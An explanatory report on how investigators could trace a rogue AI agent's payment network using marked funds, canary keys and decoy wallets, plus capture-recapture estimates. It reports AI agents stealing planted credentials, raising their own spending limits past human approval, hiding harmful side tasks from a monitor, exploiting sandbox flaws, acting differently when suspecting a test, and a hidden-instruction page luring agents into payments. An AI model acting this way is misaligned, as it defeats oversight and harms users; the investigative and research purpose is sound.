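Investigators can learn more about payee B without questioning anyone, by giving B something traceable and watching what happens to it. Marked funds are money that investigators give to a suspect, or leave for the suspect to find, so they can follow where it goes. Police do this with cash when they record the serial numbers of banknotes before an undercover purchase. A canary resource is a decoy credential, account or credit that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it sets off an alert.

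The tracing described so far depends on the agent making payments. A marker gives investigators something to follow even when the agent pays no one. A decoy key can also spread through a network whose members never pay each other, because agents that swap notes may pass it on.

### What each kind of marker can reveal

The simplest marker is an ordinary purchase, which needs no bait because sellers normally accept money. Investigators pose as a customer, buy something from a payee, and note the amount, the time and the receiving address. The ledger would show any such payment, but investigators know what this one was for. If they order payee A's data feed for $50 and no feed arrives, A is probably not a data supplier. If it does arrive, they can still see whether A's income goes to a hosting company, an exchange or the flagged agent.

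Investigators who pay in a stablecoin that its issuer can freeze have a way to stop the money later. They need the issuer's agreement beforehand, because a freeze that takes days to arrange will probably come too late. A holder who wants the frozen tokens back would have to contact the issuer, and might have to give a name.

Investigators can also leave the key to a small wallet where the suspect will read it. Whoever takes the money has to send it to another address, which gives investigators the next address to follow. *Conning the Crypto Conman* (2024) describes a test of this on human scammers. The researchers posted on Twitter asking for help with crypto wallets, and scammers replied asking for the wallets' secret keys. The researchers gave them the keys to 100 decoy wallets, each holding $1.26. Scammers emptied 35 of them into 26 addresses.

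A decoy wallet has to hold real money. *Towards a First Step to Understand the Cryptocurrency Stealing Attack on Ethereum* (2019) describes a decoy that collected thieves' addresses for six months but only pretended to make the transfers they requested. The researchers note that a careful thief could expose it by requesting a small transfer and checking whether the transaction the decoy returned existed.

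A canary credential is a fake password or access key that triggers an alert when someone uses it. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that the alert still works after a thief has taken the credential elsewhere, and that it reveals the infrastructure the thief is using. The alert usually shows a time and a network address, which may belong to a VPN (a service that hides a user's own address).

Credit for servers or model use is probably the best marker for finding a running copy, because a copy needs both. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the researchers could observe more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a copy of the flagged agent ran on such a key, the traffic could include its private instructions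 and memory, which would link it to the original much more firmly than a payment would.

| Marker | What investigators see | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded payment | The next address or account to receive the money | The next holder, and a person if the money reaches an exchange that knows its customers |
| Freezable stablecoin | The same, plus any request to lift a freeze | The next holder, perhaps a person |
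| Decoy wallet | The address that collects the balance | The next holder |
| Canary credential | Time of use and network address | A location, or the VPN in front of it |
| Server or model credit | Machines started, requests sent | A running copy |

### A different marker for each branch

An alert is much more useful if only one branch of the network could have set it off. Suppose investigators pose as three unrelated customers and order a data feed from payee A, a small website change from payee B and an errand from payee C. Each order comes with a folder of background files that includes a unique key to a cloud account with $20 of credit. None of the jobs requires the key.

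| Alert | Branch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Key 1, from a server the flagged agent rents | A | A's files reach the agent |
| Key 2, one login from a home connection | B | B, or somebody nearby, tried the key |
| Key 3, which starts a server running an agent | C | C, or someone who got the key through C, runs an agent on the credit |
| Keys 1 and 3, from the same machine | A and C | One party controls both, or both pass files to the same third party |

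If all three folders had contained the same key, the first alert would have left three candidates, and the investigators could never have seen the link between A and C. Liu and colleagues had this problem with the key they leaked on forums and in chat groups used by people who resell access to AI models. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) explains that the researchers could not always tell whether the key's user was a reseller, an unrelated stranger or somebody further along a chain of resellers.

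Separate markers are even more important for decoy wallets, since a thief can empty a wallet only once. A single wallet would have shown the Twitter researchers only the fastest scammer. With 100 wallets, they saw that some addresses collected money from several of them, which suggests that scammers were working together or that one scammer was using several names.

A company can then use its records to extend the list. The same researchers sent PayPal 101 email addresses that scammers had used to request payments, and PayPal found another 294 accounts linked to them.

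Markers can also vary over time. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) describes 120 decoy storage folders, named after large companies, on Amazon's cloud. Each contained a document with a server password that the researchers changed every hour. In one case, a visitor downloaded the document, and within two minutes a different network address tried the password that only this visitor had seen. The researchers concluded that one actor was using both addresses. They could not have told two visitors apart if both came within the same hour.

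### Middlemen who can set off the alert

A unique key shows which branch received it, but not who used it. This matters especially for AI agents because many reach their model through a router, a service that forwards requests to model providers and can read everything it forwards.

Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. According to Crosley, the researchers opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in a sealed environment, and included decoy credentials in the traffic. They counted a cloud credential as touched only if someone later used it on Amazon's cloud. Seventeen routers met this test, all of them free. One free router drained the researchers' Ethereum wallet, which held less than $50.

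Suppose payee A runs an honest agent that reads its customers' files through one of these 17 routers. The router's operator would steal key 1 and set off an alert. About 4% of the free routers used a planted credential, so theft by the operator is worth checking for whenever a payee uses a cheap router. The free routers came mostly from Chinese-language communities, and the rate may differ elsewhere.

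### Whether AI agents take the bait

AI models seem to choose obvious bait more often than human attackers do. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises *Honeyquest for LLMs*, a study by the company's researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web server logs, to 21 models and asked them to mark the lines worth attacking and the lines that looked like traps. The study collected 10,962 decisions, three for each model on each snapshot.

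The models attacked planted traps 78.5% of the time, with individual models ranging from 61% to 92%. Humans did so about 37% of the time in the original *Honeyquest* (2024), which tested 35 professionals and 12 hacking competitors.

Recognising a trap did little to stop models from attacking it. Models that identified a trap in their written reasoning still attacked it 73.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10% and attacked 68%.

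However, acting on a line is a bigger step than marking it. The models had no tools and gave a single answer each time, so a wrong mark had no consequences for them. Horizon3.ai also has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, hrbrmstr (2026) notes that these results conflict with an experiment by the company Tracebit, in which simply telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success.

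In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave models real tools and a mock database to attack. In two exploratory sessions, the model never touched the decoys around the database, because it found a genuine leaked key first. It obtained the protected records after six requests.

In the main experiment, Ghifiardi ran a small model 20 times under each of three conditions:

| Page where the key used to leak | Records stolen | Attacker identified and cut off |
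|---|---|---|
| Still leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The canary added no protection beyond what closing the leak already provided. But it identified the parties involved in 19 of 20 sessions, which is what an investigator wants. The task told the model which pages to look at, so the experiment does not measure how often an agent would find a decoy by itself.

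Ghifiardi also tested groups of agents. In one test with five attackers, three used the canary key, and the system cut them off 39 to 59 seconds after showing them the key. The other two never set off an alert. A canary can therefore miss an agent's partners, even if they are working on the same task at the same time.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that gave each of 40 vulnerable web applications an isolated copy, called a shadow. An AI model read each application's code in advance and planned decoy pages, fake credentials and other lures. A router, of a different kind from those above, monitored the traffic. Once a visitor touched a decoy or clearly attacked a likely weak point, the router sent all of that visitor's later requests to the shadow.

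Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of the 40 real applications with no defence and 5 with the planned lures and the shadow. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used, compromised 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, its count fell from 15 to none.

Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the shadow. This is useful for an investigation because the agent keeps revealing its methods without taking anything real. Fake credentials contributed little to detection and were not what first identified the attacker in any of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the basic version of the defence. The router first identified the attacker by an attack on a predicted weak point in 28 runs, a fake endpoint in 15 and a decoy page or file in 8.

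One attacker, ARTEX, reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs against the defences. The other, Opus 4.8, did so in none of its 80.

### How far this carries over to an agent with money

These attackers looked for credentials because they had instructions to break in. A flagged agent that earns and spends money may not be searching for them. The best evidence that it would still use a decoy comes from the OpenAI incidents described earlier, in which models reused another agent's access token and spent from a stranger's test wallet without being told to.

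*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes the closest experiment with a spending agent, a small set of 20 runs in which Claude Opus or Claude Haiku operated a crypto wallet. Six of the ten tasks contained a lure. Both models ignored a fake invoice and a fake trading pool. Opus also refused a malicious giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of a contract, while Haiku reported trying to follow both before a safety filter stopped it. Both models proposed sending money to a fake bridge between blockchains.

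The fake bridge was in the task's documentation, so the agent came across it while doing its job, as with Ghifiardi's canary. The models knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful, and there was only one run per model and task. Still, a decoy seems more likely to work if the agent finds it during its normal work than if it sits in a folder the agent has no reason to open.

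Decoy wallets also differ from decoy passwords because anyone can see what a wallet holds. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of catching a thief who picks one credential at random from *m* real ones and *k* canaries:

chance of an alert = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − miss rate)

With four real keys, one canary and a 5% miss rate, the chance of detection is 19%. With four canaries, it is 47.5%. The formula assumes the thief can't tell which credentials are real. An agent choosing among wallets can look up their balances, as OpenAI's model did when it needed test ether. It would skip an empty decoy and probably go straight to a funded one.

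The largest gap is that none of these experiments followed marked money from one AI agent to another. The Twitter test comes closest, but the thieves were people. An agent that finds $20 could share it with a copy, spend it on its own servers or leave it untouched for months.

Recorded payments avoid most of this uncertainty, because the agent or payee only has to accept a payment for something it already sells.

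### When the bait causes the act

A decoy can show that two parties are connected, but it is much less reliable evidence of what an agent would have done if investigators had not intervened.

If investigators gave key 1 only to payee A and it turns up on the flagged agent's server, the key somehow passed from A to the agent, however tempting it was. But if the agent then spends the $20, that doesn't prove it would have stolen from anyone else, because the investigators created the opportunity and many ordinary agents might have taken it too.

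Ghifiardi saw this happen in a test where a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions. The agent found the canary key, used it instead of its own, and lost access. In another test, a legitimate agent saw the canary and did not use it. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the usual assumption that only intruders touch a decoy can fail with AI agents.

A decoy can be much stronger evidence when unrelated agents rarely take it. Suppose copies of the flagged agent take a certain decoy 80% of the time, and the account with a shared funder from earlier, which had a 15% chance of being a copy, takes it too. If unrelated agents take the decoy only 5% of the time, the chance that the account is a copy rises to about 74%. If they take it 40% of the time, the chance rises to only about 26%. These rates are invented, but investigators could measure the rate for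 unrelated agents by offering the same decoy to agents they know to be innocent.

Inducement can also weaken evidence of a connection. If the folder asks A to forward the key to whoever runs its servers and A does, A has only followed a customer's request. The same problem arises if investigators plant text that tells an agent to make a payment. Criminals already plant such text. SC Media reports on a web page with hidden instructions telling AI agents to send 0.0012 ether to the attacker's wallet. An agent that obeyed would have a payment to a criminal on its record despite having no criminal aim.

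So a decoy should not contain instructions. Ghifiardi used only ordinary fake assets, but for a different reason. These decoys do not depend on how a particular model reacts to planted commands.

Generous decoys create another problem, because the credit could pay for a copy that would not otherwise exist. Investigators who then found the copy would be mapping a network they had helped to build. They should save their records of the network before placing any marker, so they can tell what was already there from what appeared afterwards. Whether the law allows such a trap is a separate question.

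### Innocent finders and lost markers

People and programs come across decoys for many harmless reasons. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study that used a decoy AI server, warns that visits to one are not automatically malicious, because research services constantly scan the internet. In the study of decoy storage folders, employees of one company noticed a folder bearing its name and reported it to Amazon. Another finder emailed a warning and asked for a reward.

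That study also shows how to separate the curious from the rest. Over six months, 182 network addresses downloaded the document containing the password, but only eight actors tried it on the server. Using somebody else's password is much harder to explain innocently than opening a file, though one of the eight used addresses belonging to a company that tests other firms' security.

Investigators can build a decoy in two steps, using a file that anyone might open and a key that sets off an alert only if someone deliberately tries it. They can also give the key privately to one payee instead of leaving it in public. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, proposes using lures written for language models to expose AI attackers. Such lures might keep human passers-by from setting off alerts, but an innocent person's AI assistant could still do so.

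A decoy can harm strangers directly. Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured relays (servers that pass requests on to AI models) to see who would use them. Resellers added the relays to their own services, and other people's work began passing through them. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that this traffic included 440 Codex sessions and 99 leaked credentials. According to Crosley, the researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers. Investigators who offer a suspect free model credit could likewise end up reading the private work of the suspect's customers.

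Marked money has the opposite weakness, because the targets of an investigation can exchange it. If the agent swaps marked stablecoins for ether, the stablecoins belong to whoever supplied the ether, and freezing them would hurt the supplier instead of the agent. Investigators can still trace the ether, but only with the taint rules and company records they would need for any unmarked payment.

A key cannot be swapped in this way, but anyone who has it can copy it. A recorded payment is therefore better for finding the next holder, while a key is better for finding everyone who shares the agent's files. Investigators can also cancel a key at any time, but they cannot take back ether they have sent.

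### How much to put in a decoy

The amount has to be small enough that it would not help the agent much if spent. The three keys in the example carry $60 in total, which would pay for about 11 hours at payee A's rate of $900 a week. The limit should cover the whole investigation, because otherwise investigators could keep replacing the credit and give the agent much more in total.

Very small amounts may not attract anyone. Scammers did not touch 65 of the 100 wallets that held $1.26, and nine scammers wrote back asking for deposits of $500 to $3,500. The researchers suggest that some may have thought $1.26 was not worth stealing, while others may have hoped to get more from a willing victim. Nobody has measured the smallest amount an AI agent would bother to take, so it makes sense to start low and increase the amount once if nothing happens.

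Restrictions on how the agent can spend the money are at least as useful as a low amount:

| Limit | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|
| Credit works at one cooperating provider | Loss of the trail |
| Small servers only, with no graphics processors | Paying for a copy that runs a large model |
| Credit expires after a week | Use by strangers long after the investigation |
| Stablecoin issuer agrees in advance to freeze on request | Loss of the money, if the freeze comes before a swap |
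| No instructions or urgent requests in the bait | Inducement |
| First alert leads to a short, reversible block | Harm to an innocent finder |

Ghifiardi used a block of 15 minutes. Investigators who want to keep watching could log the first use and block only further spending.

The provider or issuer has to enforce these limits, because an agent may be able to change any setting it can reach. *I-HITL* (2026) tested ten models with access to a user's email and the company Circle's wallet for AI agents. Raising the wallet's spending limit was supposed to require human approval, but an agent with access to the user's email could get past that step fairly easily. In 20 runs per model with no attack, nine of the ten models raised their own limit at least once.

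Small servers do not stop every copy from running, because a copy that uses a model through a company's paid interface could still run on them for a few hours. To prevent that entirely, investigators can use a canary key with no credit behind it, which would give the copy nothing to run on. The key would still reveal the time and network address of the first attempt to use it, but the failed login might make the copy suspicious.

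For payee B, a recorded payment is probably better. The investigators could order a real website change and pay a normal price of $50 in a freezable stablecoin. If B does the work and sends the money to an exchange account, B is acting as a freelancer would, although a front could also do freelance work. If B delivers nothing and sends $45 to the wallet that first funded the flagged agent, B is much more likely to be handling money for whoever controls that wallet.

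## Whether the agent can notice the watching and warn others

The $50 order to payee B looks like any other order, so it gives B and the agent little reason for suspicion. Other steps in an investigation are easier to notice, but they cause trouble only if the agent sees a sign, concludes that somebody is watching, and gets the rest of the network to react. An agent may see a late payment and blame the exchange, or it may be sure someone is watching but have no way to tell its partners.

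### Which steps leave a sign

Reading a public ledger leaves no trace, because anyone can search their own copy. In the running example, investigators could have followed payees A, B and C for all six weeks without the agent noticing. The agent also won't see a request for an exchange's records unless someone at the exchange talks. The agent or its payees could notice other steps in the investigation.

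| What happens | What the agent or a payee sees | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A bank or exchange holds a payment for review | The money arrives late | A backlog |
| A company asks for new identity documents | The request | A check that applies to every customer |
| An issuer freezes a payee's stablecoins | Tokens that no longer move, and usually a public record of the freeze | The payee's other dealings |
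| A tracing company publishes a label for an address | The label | A clustering error |
| An employee or a payee talks | A direct warning | A rumour |

A direct warning is the most dangerous of these because the agent hardly has to interpret it. The law often forbids banks from tipping off customers, but a freelancer whom investigators have questioned may be free to tell a client about the questioning.

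Each of the other signs is weak, but they add up. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that someone is watching, and late payments are ten times as common during an investigation as otherwise. One late payment should raise its estimate to about 9%. A new identity check, if it is equally strong evidence and unrelated to the late payment, should raise it to about 50%. Investigators therefore need to count all their visible steps together, including those of other agencies, because two teams that don't know about each other could each take a step that is safe on its own and together alarm the agent.

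Language models don't reason this neatly, and they sometimes suspect a test when nothing unusual has happened.

### How often models suspect that they are in a test

The published rates measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested and not in real use. They don't measure whether an agent notices somebody following its money.

Some of the clearest figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) compares them for two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* covers an older version. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, whose internal activity researchers examined. The last row of the table is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1,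 which describes the company's tests of the model.

| Model | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model calls out the test or refuses to answer | About 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | It mentions a test unprompted | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | It recognises a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It mentions a test unprompted | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It recognises a test when asked afterwards | 45.5% |
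| Claude Mythos Preview | Its internal activity suggests that it is considering a test | About 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | It reasons about a grader nobody mentioned, in alignment-related training tasks | About 5% |

The methods differ too much to rank all the models, but the two Opus versions can be compared with each other. Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests but mentioned them far less often, so anyone who relied on what the models wrote would have thought Opus 4.6 was less likely to suspect a test.

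Since then, models have not steadily become more or less likely to say they suspect a test. The newest versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voice this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). How often models do so also depends heavily on the setting. In long coding tasks at the start of one phase of its training, Mythos 5.1 reasoned in most episodes about a grader that had not been mentioned.

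Models also sometimes suspect they are being tested when they are not. Donnelly and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B messages that real users had sent to chatbots, and it voiced suspicion of being evaluated in 9.5% of cases. Some of those users were trying to trick a chatbot, so part of the suspicion may have been reasonable. Still, a flagged agent could mistakenly believe it is being watched, and investigators who saw it react might look for a leak that never happened.

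If the developer cooperates, its logs may contain the agent's written reasoning. A remark about investigators would be a useful warning, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the agent hasn't noticed them, as the Opus figures show.

Reading the model's internal activity does not solve this problem yet. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. None of the three families of tools they tried for reading internal activity consistently beat chance at predicting the symbol. The experiment is less informative about agents, because the training probably did not carry over to agent tasks. In one set of these tasks, the symbol appeared only 0.4% of the time even when the prompt told the model it was in an evaluation.

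### What suspicion does to behaviour

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always act on that suspicion. Anthropic used a method that translates Mythos 5.1's internal activity into text and found two patterns. In some transcripts, the model seemed to think it was being tested, never said so, and behaved well. In others, it seemed to think the environment was fake and that someone had given it a chance to take an unauthorised action, and it took the action anyway. Anthropic mostly studied an early version of the model, in transcripts its monitoring had already flagged, so these cases don't show how common either pattern is.

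Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested have produced mixed results, several of which *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voicing this awareness had little effect on what open models did in benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test reduced covert actions. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of suspicion in Sonnet 4.5, it misbehaved more in some cases.

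A flagged agent that suspected it was being watched might mislead investigators by paying only genuine suppliers for a month, so that its payments looked innocent. But in these experiments good behaviour usually meant refusing a harmful request, and none of them shows what an agent with a wallet would do.

The evidence is better on whether a model can hide its actions from a monitor when instructed to. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 ordinary work on a Linux computer along with a harmful side task, and told it not to look suspicious to a second model that was reading everything it wrote. It completed the side task undetected in about 13% of attempts with extended reasoning turned on and 22% with it off. Both rates were the highest of any Claude model in the comparison.

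The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers reasoning about monitoring, as part of what OpenAI calls metagaming. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Likewise, an agent that has not reacted to being watched so far may still react later.

### Human attackers who expected a trap

The best controlled evidence on suspicion comes from people. In the Tularosa Study, professional security testers spent a day attacking a simulated company network of 50 machines. For half of them, the network also had 50 decoy machines. The researchers told some participants in each half that there might be deception on the network and did not tell the others. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 participants.

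One of their measures was the average number of detected attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known attack, against real machines:

| | No decoys | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about deception | 3.87 | 2.90 |
| Told about deception | 3.82 | 0.87 |

Where there were no decoys, telling participants about deception barely changed this number and had no statistically significant effect on anything else the researchers measured. Some of these participants still blamed decoys for their difficulties. One reported that the network "was filled with deception", although it contained none.

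When the decoys were real, telling participants about possible deception did change their behaviour. Informed participants first touched a decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others. They also aimed more attacks at decoys, but only 11 of them tried to log in to one, compared with 22 uninformed participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning was so vague that people went looking for the deception. People started more slowly in an earlier pilot, where researchers told them specifically to expect decoys.

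An investigator's first sign that a flagged agent has become suspicious may therefore be more activity, such as small test payments or odd questions to payees before it moves larger sums. The study also suggests that a vague rumour of surveillance has little effect unless the suspect keeps running into things that seem to confirm it.

The comparison with an agent has limits. The participants faced no consequences for being caught, and they had one day for work that usually takes much longer. People also get tired and frustrated. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that participants who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt, which may partly explain their loss of progress. A language model might not lose progress in this way.

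### Copies that react alike without a message

A group of human suspects usually needs a warning before they all change their plans, but copies of an agent may not need one. The copies have the same weights, so if they also have similar instructions and see similar evidence, each may reach the same decision alone.

Suppose an exchange asks 20 copies, all with accounts in borrowed names, for new identity documents on the same morning. Each copy might decide on its own to withdraw its money. On the ledger, the withdrawals would look as if a leader had ordered them, and investigators might waste weeks searching for one. Blocking the copies' message board the night before would not have prevented the withdrawals, because the copies didn't need to communicate to make the same decision.

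No published experiment has tested this with surveillance, but Anthropic's tests show how alike separate runs of one model can be. In one test, models were given computer tasks that began with a login screen, but no password. Every Claude model tested looked for a way to log in on every task, typically by guessing common passwords. Some training tasks had accidentally rewarded this, so the shared reaction probably came from shared training. The runs differed more in how far they went. Mythos 5.1 tried more serious workarounds in only about 20% of runs.

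Another test asked models to do something harmless, such as using a variable named "foo", 1% of the time. Random choice would have produced about 40 such runs out of 4,000. When the models had to find their own source of randomness, none of the runs did it. When the prompt included a random string, some did, though Mythos 5.1 stayed below the 1% target. Copies may therefore struggle to act differently from each other, even on purpose, unless they can see different information.

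Copies can still behave differently. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, one run out of thousands exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Real copies also build up different memories as they work, which should make them behave less alike over time.

The copies' resemblance matters most for how suddenly a network can change. Suppose each of 20 copies has a 5% chance of fleeing when it sees a certain sign. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one flees and almost no chance that all of them do. If they always decide alike, there is a 95% chance that none flee and a 5% chance that all 20 flee together. On average, one copy flees in both cases, but when the copies decide alike, investigators don't get the early warning of one copy fleeing before the others.

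Since the shared reaction depends on the copies seeing similar evidence, investigators can make it less likely by staggering when each copy sees it. An exchange could send its document requests over several weeks as part of its normal reviews. If the first copy ignores its request, the others probably will too, but if it flees, investigators can hold back the remaining requests.

A copy could also reason about the other copies directly, using its own decision to predict theirs. Anthropic measures how far its models consider only the direct effects of their actions, and Mythos 5.1 scored similarly to earlier models.

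### When silence is the warning

Computer systems often use a heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals so that other machines can detect that the sender has failed when the messages stop. The agent's $900 payment to Payee A every Monday could work the same way. If investigators freeze the agent's money on a Friday, A will know on Monday that something is wrong, even if investigators have blocked every channel between A and the agent.

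This sets a deadline for the compromise of stopping the agent and then watching its payees. Before a freeze, investigators can list the agent's regular payments and messages and check when the next one is due. If the Monday payment is the only regular contact, a freeze on Friday leaves about three days before A could notice, while a freeze on Monday evening leaves almost a week. If the agent also posts a note every hour, investigators have at most an hour.

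Investigators could try to keep the contact going by paying A every week or imitating the agent's messages. But the payments would fund a possible copy, and the imitation would fail if the network's members sign their messages, as agents on the Hugging Face message board learned to do.

A missed payment can also help show what A is. A data seller would probably send a reminder and then cut off the feed. A copy with no other income might start spending its savings or cancelling servers. If A simply stops, the evidence is weak, because either could do that.

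An agent may also go silent for innocent reasons, such as a server crash or prepaid credit running out. A network that scattered after every missed contact would be scattering constantly, so its members may wait for a second one before acting, though investigators can't count on that.

### Telling a reaction from a coincidence

Suppose payee B's exchange asks B for new documents on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the flagged agent moves its $40,000 to a new address. B may have warned the agent, or the agent may have already been planning the move. To judge which is more likely, investigators need a log of their own visible steps, with the time of each step and who could have seen it. They also need to know how often the agent normally makes such moves.

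Suppose the agent made an unusual move on 6 of the 60 days before investigators did anything visible, or 10% of days. Investigators then take four visible steps, and an unusual move follows three of them within a day. If the moves were unrelated to the steps and each day were independent, unusual moves would follow three or more of the four steps only about 0.4% of the time.

Unusual moves often come in bursts, so coincidences are more common than this calculation suggests. A simple check is to shift the four dates together through the 60 quiet days and count how often they match just as well. This doesn't assume that the days are independent, but with only 60 days it can't show that the odds of a coincidence are much below 1 in 60.

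The agent can also seem to be reacting to investigators when both are just keeping to the working week. Investigators and exchanges mostly act on weekdays, as do many of the businesses the agent deals with. If the exact day of a visible step doesn't matter, investigators can choose a working day at random. If they do this for one step each week, and the agent makes one unusual move each week, always on a working day, the chance that the move and the step fall on the same day three weeks in a row by coincidence is 1 in 125.

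Comparisons with other accounts help rule out a common cause. If an exchange changes its rules, unrelated customers will move money too. A jump in network fees or an update to the model could also change many agents' behaviour on the same day, including copies that have never communicated.

Investigators can compare the agent's moves after confidential requests to an exchange with its moves after their own private searches of the ledger, which it can't see. If its moves keep following the requests but not the searches, someone at the exchange may be leaking information.

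A reaction can also reveal a connection that doesn't appear in the payments. Suppose only payee A receives a request for documents, and payee C empties its wallet the next day. Shared habits among copies can't explain this, because C didn't see the request. Either C heard about it from A, perhaps through someone else, or the timing is a coincidence. If C does this on 10% of days, one match is weak evidence, but three in a row would be hard to dismiss. Such reactions could expose partners that the agent never pays, but that doesn't justify a visible step the investigation doesn't otherwise need, since the step might scatter the network.

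Investigators should decide in advance which changes will count as a reaction to an investigative step and how soon after the step they must occur. If investigators check ten unrelated kinds of change, each with a 5% chance of a false match, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look like a reaction.

If nothing changes after a visible step, the agent may have missed it or seen nothing suspicious in it. It may also have noticed and decided to wait, or warned others through a channel investigators can't see. The agents on the German wiki posted their warning and made their backup copies in public, but a network that exchanges private messages could warn its members and make copies without any change in its payments.

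## How complete the map is, and when more watching stops helping

Investigators can't count the network members they have missed, but they can estimate the number from the overlap between two separate searches. If the second search mostly turns up members that the first already found, few are probably missing. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals such as fish. They mark and release one catch, then check how many of the next catch are marked.

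Suppose the flagged agent turns out to belong to a larger network. One team traces payments and identifies 40 member wallets. Another team works from hosting companies' records of server rentals and identifies 30, of which 12 are also on the first list. The payments team therefore found 12 of the 30 rental wallets, or 40%. If it found the same share of the whole network, its 40 wallets are 40% of the total:

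estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different wallets, so about 42 are missing. Even if every assumption behind the method holds, chance makes this estimate imprecise. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 75 to 157 wallets, so between about 17 and 99 could be missing.

Short lists make the estimate worse. *Reducing effects of dispersal on the bias of 2-sample mark-recapture estimators*, a study of stream fish, calculates that a common version of the formula gives an answer about 30% too low on average when there are 100 fish and each has a 10% chance of being caught on each visit. With a 20% chance, the error is about 1%.

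The result is also a number of wallets, and one agent may have several. Errors in matching the lists would change the total too. If investigators failed to recognise 3 of the 12 shared wallets, they would calculate a total of 133.

### Active members and quiet ones

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a wallet no more likely to be on the other. Very active members probably break this assumption, because they both make more payments and rent more servers. In the following invented network, the true total is 180, but the lists are exactly the same length as before:

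| Members | True number | Found through payments | Found through rentals | Found both ways | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Quiet | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 33 |
| All | 180 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 58 |

The formula still gives 100. Investigators would think they had found 58% of the network when they had found 32%. Binette and Steorts (2021) prove in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that with two lists, this kind of difference in visibility always makes the estimate too low.

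A correction exists, but it needs a number that the lists can't supply. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, use the odds ratio, which is how many times higher the odds of being on one list are for members who are on the other. With two lists, the number missing is:

(only on list 1 × only on list 2 / on both) × odds ratio = (28 × 18 / 12) × odds ratio = 42 × odds ratio

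An odds ratio of 1 gives the original 42 missing, and a ratio of 2 gives 84 missing and a total of 142. Investigators who think the ratio is between 1 and 3 should report a total of 100 to 184, before allowing for chance. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) warns that models can fit the observed lists equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. It recommends giving no estimate if investigators can't find a suitable assumption.

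Investigators' methods can create the same problem. If the rental team starts from wallets that the payments team has already found, the two teams' lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes how something similar may happen in hospitals, because the doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting the case elsewhere. It recommends using at least three sources.

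AI agents that help with the search may share blind spots too. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) advises having each agent nominate items separately, recording which agent found what, and reporting the share of items found as a range.

More lists help, but the estimate can still be very uncertain. Binette and Steorts re-examined a British study of modern slavery, in which organisations such as the police and charities had identified 2,744 potential victims. The government estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 in 2013. One later method gave a range of 10,000 to 15,000, but a very slight change to one of its settings widened the range to between 10,000 and 30,000.

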